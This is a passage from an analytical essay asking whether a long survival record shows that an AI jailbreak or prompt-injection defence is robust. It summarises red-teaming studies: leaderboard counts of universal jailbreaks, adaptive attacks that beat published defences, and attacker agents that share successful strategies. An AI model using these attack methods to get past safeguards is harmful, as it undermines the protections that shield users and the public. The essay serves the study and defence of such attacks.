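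Counting attacks also requires a unit that means the same thing throughout, which is much harder to find for attacks than for time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that runs red-teaming competitions, reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, which produced 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. But only 1,179 participants, about 26%, achieved any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have made only a few attempts. Even so, a thousand attempts by a successful participant probably test a defence much more severely than a thousand by a participant picked at random.

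The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on what the attacker asks for. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. The talk attributes the gap to companies' investment in protecting a few high-risk subjects. Hours of attack on one subject should therefore not count towards a model's record on another.

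### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models by running the same collection of jailbreaks against them and estimating what it would cost to find one that works reliably. FAR.AI tested four models in the week of 29 June 2026 and three newer ones in the week of 13 July. The main comparison covers the latest model from each of four companies: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

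Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques, most of which they adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request. The rest are 21 supporting additions, 17 ways of transforming text or media and 6 follow-up messages. The techniques combine into more than 10^8 valid attacks, too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

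The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, every combination was first tested on only 8 requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tested on 24 new ones, and those that again succeeded on at least half were tested on the full 72.

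| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had none. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, though both models were weaker overall. The expert-built set found ten for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

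Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-built combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. An expert-built combination was therefore about twelve times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak against Grok, and about twenty-six times as likely against Gemini. This is another reason not to measure exposure by the raw number of attempts.

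But the success rates of the two sets were closely correlated across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains (rank correlation 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert strengthened attacks on the same weak points that random search had already exposed, rather than finding new kinds of weakness.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate is roughly

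price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works,

with a correction for successful combinations that are near-copies of one another. Outside biology, it comes to between $102 and $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

If no combination works, the formula divides by zero and gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues avoid this by replacing the zero with −ln(0.05), or about 3. A test that averages three successes has a 5% chance of yielding none, so a run without successes rules out a higher average at 95% confidence. This gives a lower bound on the cost of $14,200 per domain. The bound stays between $12,500 and $14,200 when they vary the rules for screening combinations.

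Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. But the formula gives a lower bound on the average cost, so some attackers could spend less. If the true average were $14,200, about one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within the first $1,420. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, adds that the figures assume the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools, and that they measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

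Companies have released newer models since July. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, on chemical weapons and a 2.9% chance on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. These figures are not comparable with FAR.AI's results, because a break on one request is much easier than a universal jailbreak. But the risk can accumulate quickly over repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker seeking help with chemical weapons would have an even chance of a break by about the 49th attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra and the 12th on Gemini 4 Neon.

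### What a thousand failures rule out

The substitution of 3 for 0 is an instance of a general rule for tests without a single success. Suppose a share p of all the possible combinations would work against a model. The chance that n random draws all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 1,000 failures, an observer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. Out of 10^8 combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. So although FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, about 300,000 combinations could still work.

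The same formula gives the likelihood ratio of FAR.AI's random test, which is a strong test for some kinds of fragility and a weak one for others.

| Share of combinations that work | Number that work, out of 10^8 | Chance of passing 1,000 random draws | Likelihood ratio in favour of a model with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (as found for Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1,800,000 | about 1 in 77 million | about 77 million |
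| 0.3% | 300,000 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 |

The test nearly proves that Claude Fable 5 is less vulnerable to these techniques than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one combination that works, and the test provides almost no evidence on whether ten thousand of the combinations would work against Fable 5.

Laplace's urn gives a similar result from the attacker's side. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, then after 1,000 failures there is an even chance that at least one of the next 1,000 random combinations succeeds, and about a 91% chance that at least one of the next 10,000 does. The starting assumption is probably too pessimistic for the best-defended models, but 10,000 combinations is not many for an attacker with automated tools.

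The 3/n rule assumes that the draws are independent and that each combination is equally likely to be drawn. FAR.AI instead gave each core strategy an equal share of the draws, so the figure of 300,000 is right only if the strategies have similar numbers of combinations. With equal shares, each strategy received only about 43 random draws, so the 95% bound for a single strategy is nearly 7%, higher than the 6.3% found for Grok 4.5 overall. Claude Fable 5 could be as weak against one strategy as Grok 4.5 is on average, and the random test might well have missed it.

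The 500 expert-built combinations tighten the bound, though nobody can calculate by how much. If each counted for twelve to twenty-six random draws, the ratio found with the weaker models, the expert set would equal roughly 6,000 to 13,000 draws and the bound would fall to between 20,000 and 50,000 working combinations. But the expert could break those weaker models, and experience of what tends to work may help much less against a model on which none of it worked.

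A count of zero successful attacks also depends on whether the judge recognises a success. Three automated evaluators scored each response, and Timm and colleagues compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses as jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cyber.

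If the evaluators overlook 23.6% of successes, a combination has to work on about 98% of requests to meet the 75% threshold. One that worked on 90% would be recorded as working on about 69% and would not be counted. The miss rate may be different for the strongest models, but the study could not measure it because the human reviewers found no real jailbreaks in a sample of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

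The largest omission is adaptive attacks that search against the live target. Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded them because of their cost, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI likewise described the leaderboard as deliberately not the hardest possible test. The bound of 300,000 therefore covers only attacks that somebody can write down in advance from these 67 techniques.

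According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, after the jailbreak was fixed. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later. Its clean result is good evidence that the repaired system resists common techniques, but it does not mean that the model had never been broken.

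These objections weaken the comparison between models less than they weaken the absolute figures. All four models faced the same combinations and the same evaluators, and their ranking did not change when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind the cost estimates. A company could reasonably use the ranking to choose between the four, but to decide whether the best of them is safe enough, it would need to know about the attacks that FAR.AI left out.

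### Failures that nobody reports

In FAR.AI's study, the people who made the attempts also counted the failures. When a defence is in public use, attackers know which attempts succeeded but often have good reason not to tell anyone. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because companies patch the widely circulated ones. An attacker who publishes a working method can therefore expect companies to patch it. The victim of a prompt injection may not know about the attack.

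Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only part of it. If a medical trial ends while a patient is still alive, the researchers know that the patient survived the trial but not how long the patient will live. "No known break in two years" is a less informative kind of censored observation, because the defence may have failed in the third month without anyone reporting it.

The cost of this uncertainty is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that the attacks so far would have broken a fragile defence, and r the chance that the public would have heard about it. A fragile defence then keeps a clean public record with probability 1 − qr. If a robust defence never breaks, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is

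1 / (1 − qr).

With q at 95% and every break reported, the ratio is 20, as in the strong test above. It falls to 6.9 if the public hears of nine breaks in ten, to 1.9 if it hears of half, and to 1.2 if it hears of one in five, which is barely better than the weak test. More attacks cannot make up for unreported breaks, because even if q is 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − r), where r is the share of breaks that the public hears of. If half of all breaks stay secret, a clean record can at most double the odds that a defence is robust.

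Late reports have a milder version of the same effect, and they matter more when attack pressure is growing. Suppose every break becomes public, but only after three months. If pressure doubles every six months, a two-year-old defence has received nearly a third of its total exposure in the last three months, and any breaks from that period are not yet public.

Responsible researchers cause some of this delay. FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June and announced the leaderboard on 29 July. It gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, and the public version leaves out details that could help an attacker. This is sensible, but for about a month the public could not have learned from FAR.AI's work that hundreds of universal jailbreaks existed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also mentions that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

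A company can see more than the public because it has records of what its model wrote, but it still has to recognise the successful attacks among them. If it searches those records with the same classifier that let an attack through, it will probably miss it again. FAR.AI's evaluators missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks even though they had the harmful request and a list of what a harmful answer would contain, neither of which a company usually has when it searches ordinary traffic.

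Silence is better evidence that a defence is unbroken when many people with different motives would have had to stay quiet about a break. If one in five successful attackers would report a break, the chance that nobody reports it is 80% with one successful attacker and about 11% with ten independent ones. The calculation fails if all ten belong to one criminal group or bought the method from the same seller on condition that they keep it secret. A company can improve the evidence by paying for reports, provided it pays enough to attract people who would otherwise use or sell the method.

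## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

The number of past attacks is a better guide to a defence's robustness than the number of years it has survived, but only if future attacks resemble past ones (premise 6 of the reconstructed argument). Unlike a gale hitting a building, an adaptive attacker searches for weak points and learns something from each failed attempt, so later attacks may differ from earlier ones.

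### Searching instead of sampling

A combination lock with six dials has a million combinations, and a thief who tries them in random order needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Suppose the lock has a fault that makes each dial click when it reaches the right digit. A thief who listens can solve the dials one at a time and needs at most 60 attempts. The lock may already have withstood 10,000 attempts by thieves who weren't listening, but a lock without the fault would have been equally likely to withstand them, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about whether the lock clicks.

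An attacker can learn from a model's refusals. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps by having AI models attack other AI models in simulated tasks, such as getting a coding assistant to reveal a previous user's password. In one experiment every attacker had up to 15 attempts, but only half of the attackers could see their own earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none, even though both groups had the same exposure if we count only the attempts allowed. The experiment was small, and the true success rate without memory could be nearly 10%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

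In the main benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro competed against one another in 945 contests. The attackers' success rate on the first attempt was 0% against Claude and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth attempt, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. Extra attempts would have produced some of this increase even without learning, so the memory experiment is better evidence of what adaptation adds.

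A defence's long record of resisting attacks can fail to predict how it will fare against a better attacker. By the autumn of 2026, fixed lists of prompt injections had stopped working on leading models, and attacks reused from a large public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether Google had solved the problem. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an attacker tries to make a model take an action unrelated to its user's task, and used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for injections that worked. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios against each of three weaker attacking models, which had 150 attempts per scenario.

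That amounts to about 45,000 attempts without a success, which would put the success rate below about 1 in 15,000 by the 3/n rule if the attempts were independent. The team then used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker. It succeeded in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each, or at least once in about every 1,150 attempts, and in 34 scenarios when it had up to 320 attempts. The bound was roughly right for the three weaker attackers (a repeat run with one of them put Argon's resistance at 99.1%), but wrong by a factor of more than ten for the stronger one. A statistical bound of this kind applies only to further attempts by the same attackers.

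The figures are for the model alone, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the other protections that Google puts around it. Most of the actions they tried to provoke were also harmless, so the model could not rely on recognising harm to refuse them. A deployed product should therefore resist more attacks than the model did in these tests.

### Twelve defences that passed their original tests

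Researchers had already met this problem with adversarial images, pictures altered so that a classifier mislabels them. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting them. A year later, with Anish Athalye, they showed that another group of defences gave "a false sense of security". Florian Tramèr and others were still breaking newly published defences in 2020. Most defences could be broken with variants of simple, well-known attacks. The main exception was a form of training in which developers kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned. It made the classifier robust, but only to the kinds of attack used in the training.

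Carlini and Tramèr also helped repeat the exercise for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, drawing on gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red teaming, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For the human red teaming, more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge.

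Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols and instructs the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model is less likely to neglect the request. Attack success rates against these defences were as low as 1% in a static test. Nasr and colleagues reported rates above 95% against both when they used an automated search adapted to the defences, though the full results for Spotlighting are more varied.

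| Model | Static test, no defence | Static test, Spotlighting | Adaptive search, no defence | Adaptive search, Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection, so little of that result is due to Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, no static attack succeeded with or without Spotlighting, so the static test is not evidence that the defence works. The adaptive search succeeded less often on that model with Spotlighting than without it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness, which fits the first three rows better than the fourth.

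MELON, another of the 12, runs a model twice on the same material. The first run follows the user's request, and the second replaces that request with an instruction to summarise. If the model takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes that action to the material rather than the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time, and one given the full design succeeded 95% of the time. Knowledge of the defence helped, but the attacker's ability to keep trying and learn from the results accounted for most of the success.

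Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also largely followed each designer's own test procedure, so a defence broken 71% of the time is not necessarily better than one broken 95% of the time. The 12 defences were not a random sample. The team left out designs in which the system plans its actions before reading any untrusted material. Most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against those designs, so they need to be assessed separately.

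### The same gap in other tests

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, had found a similar gap a few months earlier. They tested eight defences against prompt injection on two small AI agents, and bypassed every one with a success rate above 50%. To separate the effect of tailoring an attack to a defence from the strength of the attack method itself, they compared two versions of the same method, one developed against an undefended agent and the other against the defence it would face.

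| Defence | Agent | Attack developed without the defence | Attack developed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks incoherent text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter that blocks incoherent text | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording of incoming material | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording of incoming material | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

An owner who saw only the bottom row's result for the general-purpose attack might have thought rewording was a reasonable defence. Running that attack another thousand times would have made the 8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 54%. But the test favoured the attacker: Zhan and colleagues had full access to the inner workings of the agents and defences, the models were small even for 2025, and they did not combine defences.

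Attackers needed less access in more recent tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that three defences, including MELON, had low attack success rates in static tests but rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The attackers could see only the results of their attempts. The 50% figure probably overstates the average attack success rate, because the adaptive test used 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

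*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) measured how long defences last under continuous adaptive attack. An attacking model made ten attempts per round to extract three secrets from a target model, which was tested with eight different defences and with none. After 25 rounds, none of the defended versions had suffered a near-complete leak. In longer runs, a set of filters on incoming messages failed in round 39 and instructions never to reveal credentials failed in round 49. Marking off the user's text failed in round 84, ranking the developer's instructions above the user's in round 247, and placing security rules at both ends of the prompt in round 277.

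Each defence went through a long period with only minor leaks, then failed almost completely in a single round. The last one to fail had withstood about 2,760 attacks without a serious leak before it broke. Nasr and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a defence called Data Sentinel. The attacker scored poorly at first, found a few partial successes, and then improved rapidly. In this kind of search, an unbroken run of failed attacks can mean that the attacker is still learning.

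One measure did hold, a filter in the application's own code that blocked any response containing text from the secret prompt. Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems that used it. However, the filter and the scoring system both searched for exact matches, so a secret that the model had reworded or encoded would have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The results therefore show only that word-for-word leaks stopped. This is probably because the filter does not depend on a model's judgement, and later comparisons with other kinds of security support this explanation. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of security testing.

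Zhang, Zhong and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, that adaptive attacks beat defended web-browsing agents about 92% of the time. A fixed set of deceptive pages had already beaten the undefended agents about 90% of the time, and most of the defences barely lowered that rate, so adaptation could add little. Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots. When SnapGuard protected agents that read both the screenshot and the page's code, the fixed attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time, but attackers who could revise a page up to ten times succeeded 80.6% of the time.

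Zhang and colleagues also tried adapting a defence by retraining another detector on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90% to zero, but the detector now raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups, depending on the type of agent, compared with about 1% before. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The team did not report new adaptive attacks on the retrained detector, so the zero is another result for fixed attacks only.

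### Whether earlier strength carries over

The Lindy argument can hold even as attackers improve, as long as earlier differences in strength still matter. In these experiments, they only sometimes did.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the same four Gemini models against attackers of different ability. The weakest attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon, each with 150 attempts per scenario.

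| Defending model | Resisted the weakest attacker | Resisted the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

Every model did worse against the stronger attacker, but the ranking hardly changed, so someone who had seen only the first column would have chosen the right model. The long campaigns by Deep and colleagues also give the Lindy argument some support. Of the five defences that broke, three had done so by round 84, while the two still unbroken at round 100 lasted about another 150 and 180 rounds. The defences that survived the early rounds were the stronger ones, but with only five defences and apparently one long run for each, this could easily be luck.

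Against fixed attacks on agents that read the page's code, SnapGuard looked far stronger than DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task. Attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time against SnapGuard and 70.4% against DeAction. Under adaptive attack, the rates were 80.6% and 74.1%, which put DeAction slightly ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from one check on the page's visual complexity, so its good record depended on a feature that the fixed pages happened to share.

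The difference may come from the type of attack used. All the attackers in the Gemini comparison were adaptive, and the stronger one did the same kind of search more skilfully. SnapGuard earned its good record against attackers who did not search at all. If this explanation is right, survival under adaptive attack can identify the better of two defences even when it gives a poor estimate of how long either will last, but survival under static attack may not identify the better one.

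### When a discovery spreads

The earlier example of a hundred companies with a hundred filters assumed that the filters break separately. Suppose instead that all hundred companies buy the same filter and that two attackers work on each company's copy. Each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a working method within a year. If the attackers don't share methods, each company has about a 2% chance of a break that year. If they all share, a discovery by any of the 200 attackers breaks every copy, and each company's chance rises to 87%.

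When companies share a defence, all 200 attackers test the same product, so a year without a break is much better evidence about it than one company could collect alone. But the selection in Ord's model needs some copies to fail while others survive, and identical copies fail together, so a company cannot infer from its own year without a break that it has one of the stronger copies. Each user's chance of a break can also jump from almost zero to near certainty on the day somebody publishes a method, with no earlier decline as a warning.

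Kurakin and colleagues measured how much attackers gain by sharing successful strategies. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash and started afresh in each scenario, the defender resisted in 35% of scenarios. When attackers could save successful strategies to a common store and reuse them in later scenarios, the defender resisted in only 5%. Against a weaker attacker, sharing reduced the defender's resistance from 91% to 61%. The defending model stayed the same throughout, but its later scenarios became more dangerous because of what attackers had learned in earlier ones.

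People share methods too. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another, which may make the strategies look more universal than they are.

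Some attacks that work on one model fail on others. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on a Chinese open model but on none of the closed models. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. These attacks worked 67% of the time on the model they had first beaten, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. Zhang and colleagues found that web pages developed against one agent beat two others between 84% and 95% of the time without further work, although those agents had been easy to beat from the start. An attack is therefore usually most dangerous to other users of the same model or filter, and a popular defence has many of them.

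### Whether such attackers are realistic

A defender of the Lindy argument could reply that almost nobody faces attackers like these. Real attackers have limited time and money, and most try a few tricks from the internet and give up. A defence that stops those people is useful even if a research team could break it. Much of this is true. Dziemian and colleagues say that their participants had more information than a typical attacker, because they could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Some of the automated searches run by Nasr and colleagues received a filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider would rarely see.

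These researchers allowed for large budgets but often didn't need them. When the automated searches by Nasr and colleagues succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The attackers of web agents had at most ten rounds. A company could make even 50 attempts difficult by suspending accounts after repeated violations, but this works less well against prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of a similar agent and then use the finished attack on strangers' agents.

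The human contest also allows a rough test of deterrence, because participants attacked the same task with and without a defence and did not know which was which. MELON did well on some models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, but on GPT-5 it made little difference. With the Protect AI detector, a filter that looks for injected instructions, attacks succeeded more often on several models than with no defence, and on one the rate rose from 12.8% to 32.5%. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The people who attempted each challenge differed in skill, which makes all of these comparisons unreliable, including the favourable ones. Still, a defence that reduced the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% would be worth having, even if a determined attacker could eventually beat it.

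The value of deterrence depends on how much harm a single success can do. If a shop's chatbot occasionally gives an undeserved discount, stopping 99% of attempts prevents nearly 99% of the loss. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, one success by someone able and willing to use that help may cause most of the harm, and that person is likely to be among the more persistent attackers. The difference between the two cases shrinks when a skilled attacker publishes a working method, because casual attackers can then use it too.

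Deterrence also supports a different conclusion from the Lindy argument. A long record against casual attackers suggests that they will keep failing as long as their tools stay the same. But they increasingly use the same general-purpose models as everyone else. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios when its attacker was an older model and in 31% when its attacker was Gemini 4 Argon. An attacker could gain that advantage by switching to a newer model, without becoming more skilled or patient.

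## Whether a jailbreak defence is non-perishable

Taleb limits the Lindy effect to non-perishable things, so the reconstructed argument needs premise 4, that a jailbreak defence is non-perishable. A defence seems to meet this condition as he words it. *The Surprising Truth* (2012), an article adapted from *Antifragile*, applies the effect to "anything informational or cultural, as opposed to physical". A safety instruction is text, and a classifier is a long list of numbers. Neither wears out, and a company can make unlimited perfect copies of both.

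### What the word leaves out

Ord argues that informational content is neither necessary nor sufficient for the Lindy effect. People are partly informational, because they carry a genetic code that lets their bodies repair damage, but they are not Lindy. Buildings are Lindy, but they don't seem to be any more informational than people.

Some perishable things also show the Lindy effect. Many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses produce huge numbers of offspring and do little to protect them, so the risk of death is highest at the start of life. A frog that has survived its first weeks can expect more remaining life than one that has just hatched. Ord notes that ageing may eventually raise the risk again, but expected remaining life still grows over much of the lifespan.

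Taleb is also inconsistent about things whose hazard rate is constant. In *The Surprising Truth*, he allows that an old technology and a new one might have the same additional life expectancy. In his notes to *Antifragile*, his formula for perishable things is the exponential curve, which also gives the same expected remaining life at every age. A defence with a constant hazard rate would be non-perishable by the first account and perishable by the second.

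Asking how a defence's hazard changes with age is therefore more useful than asking whether the defence is perishable. According to Ord's results, expected remaining life can still grow with age if the hazard's scale is unknown and the hazard is constant or rises moderately, but not if the hazard rises exponentially.

Some old technologies, such as newspapers and landline telephones, are in decline. According to Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb* (2012), Taleb answers such counterexamples by saying that life expectancy is an average, which other information can override. Actuarial tables give a forty-year-old man another forty-four years, but expecting that of a forty-year-old with cancer would be a mistake. This reply means that the counterexamples don't refute the claim about averages, but it also makes the claim less useful for safeguards. An owner who learns that attackers have obtained a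 classifier's design should rely on that knowledge rather than on the average for classifiers of the same age.

### How an unchanged defence gets weaker

A jailbreak defence can weaken without changing, because its strength depends on its surroundings. In the same way, a mathematics exam that a school reuses every year can become a worse test. Students may pass the questions on to the next year's class, the school may add geometry to the course, which the old paper doesn't cover, or students may start bringing calculators that do the sums for them.

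A jailbreak defence weakens as attackers learn how it works, much as an exam does when students pass on the questions. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the defence is weaker against everyone who reads it. This is hard to reverse because nobody can make attackers forget it. But the weakening is mostly limited to that defence and similar ones, and attackers have less left to learn about a defence that many people have already studied. Past exposure is therefore a reasonable guide to how much more a defence will weaken in this way.

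The model behind the defence can also change, as the mathematics course did. A filter that checks only text offers no protection against a request inside a picture once the model can read pictures. New ways of using a model can also weaken a defence. *Illusory Safety* (2025) examined the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then allowed customers to fine-tune, or train further on their own examples. The companies had added protections such as restrictions on the training data, but these models still shared vulnerabilities already known in others. A model's refusal training may be sound when the company finishes it but much less so once customers can retrain the model.

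A more capable model also makes a jailbreak more valuable to attackers, even if the defence is no easier to break. A jailbreak of a model that knows little chemistry gives an attacker little help with chemistry. If a company puts a much more capable model behind the same filter, the filter will probably attract more skilled attackers.

Better attack tools are the equivalent of the calculators. They can weaken every defence at once, as happened when Kurakin and colleagues gave the same defending models a stronger attacker. Even then, past strength can help to identify the better defence.

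These causes call for different corrections to a safeguard's record. The company chooses when to change the protected model, so it can treat attacks from before a major change as evidence about a different system. It doesn't control when attackers get better tools, but it can test an old defence with each new generation of attacking model. To find out whether a weakness comes from the new protected model or the new tools, it can run the old attacks against the new model and the new attacks against the old one.

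### What has actually survived

Companies replace models and classifiers every few months, so a safeguard's age is often ambiguous. Suppose a company has filtered its chatbot's answers for two years and replaced the filter several times, most recently three months ago. The rule that median remaining life equals age gives the current filter three more months and the filtering programme two more years. The idea of filtering text for forbidden content is older than chatbots and should last longer still.

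| What has survived | What would end it | What a long record under attack supports |
|---|---|---|
| This classifier, unchanged | An attack that gets past it | The classifier resists attacks of the kinds it has faced |
| The company's safeguards | The company can no longer keep them working | The company is good at finding and repairing weaknesses |
| The idea of filtering answers | Developers stop finding it useful | Filtering is worth its cost, though any particular filter may be weak |

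Someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot today needs to know about the current filter. The company's record is relevant if the same people, tests and budget produced the new filter. The survival of the idea is much less relevant, because good and bad filters use the same idea. All four companies in FAR.AI's main comparison train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two of the models held up in the tests and the other two were cheap to break.

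An idea can even be Lindy when none of its instances are. Suppose attackers break each filter after six months on average, regardless of its age, and that engineers build a new filter from each working one equally often. Let r be the rate of both events, or one-sixth per month. If the family starts with a single filter, a standard result for branching processes gives the chance that at least one unbroken member remains after time t:

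S(t) = 1 / (1 + rt).

For large t this is a power law with α = 1. The median remaining life of a family that has reached age t is t + 1/r, so a two-year-old family has an even chance of lasting another thirty months. But each filter in it has a median remaining life of only about four months, however old that filter is. Old families last because they tend to have many filters, and attackers would have to break all of them before engineers built more.

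Taleb holds that the Lindy effect applies at every level of detail, to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord offers radioactive isotopes as a counterexample. A mixed group of isotopes shows the effect because the short-lived ones disappear first, but no single isotope does. Likewise, old filters could outlast new ones across the industry even if age doesn't help predict how much longer a filter of one particular design will last.

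### The Red Queen

The best-known theory of survival among rivals that keep adapting comes from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen. According to *Do species age* (Žliobaitė, 2017), he found that old and young species with similar ways of life had about the same chance of extinction. This surprised him because he had expected older species to be more likely to die out.

Van Valen published the result in 1973. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, describes evidence from groups as different as single-celled foraminifera, ammonites, reptiles and mammals. In almost every group, survival followed the exponential curve, so how long a lineage had lasted did not predict how much longer it would last.

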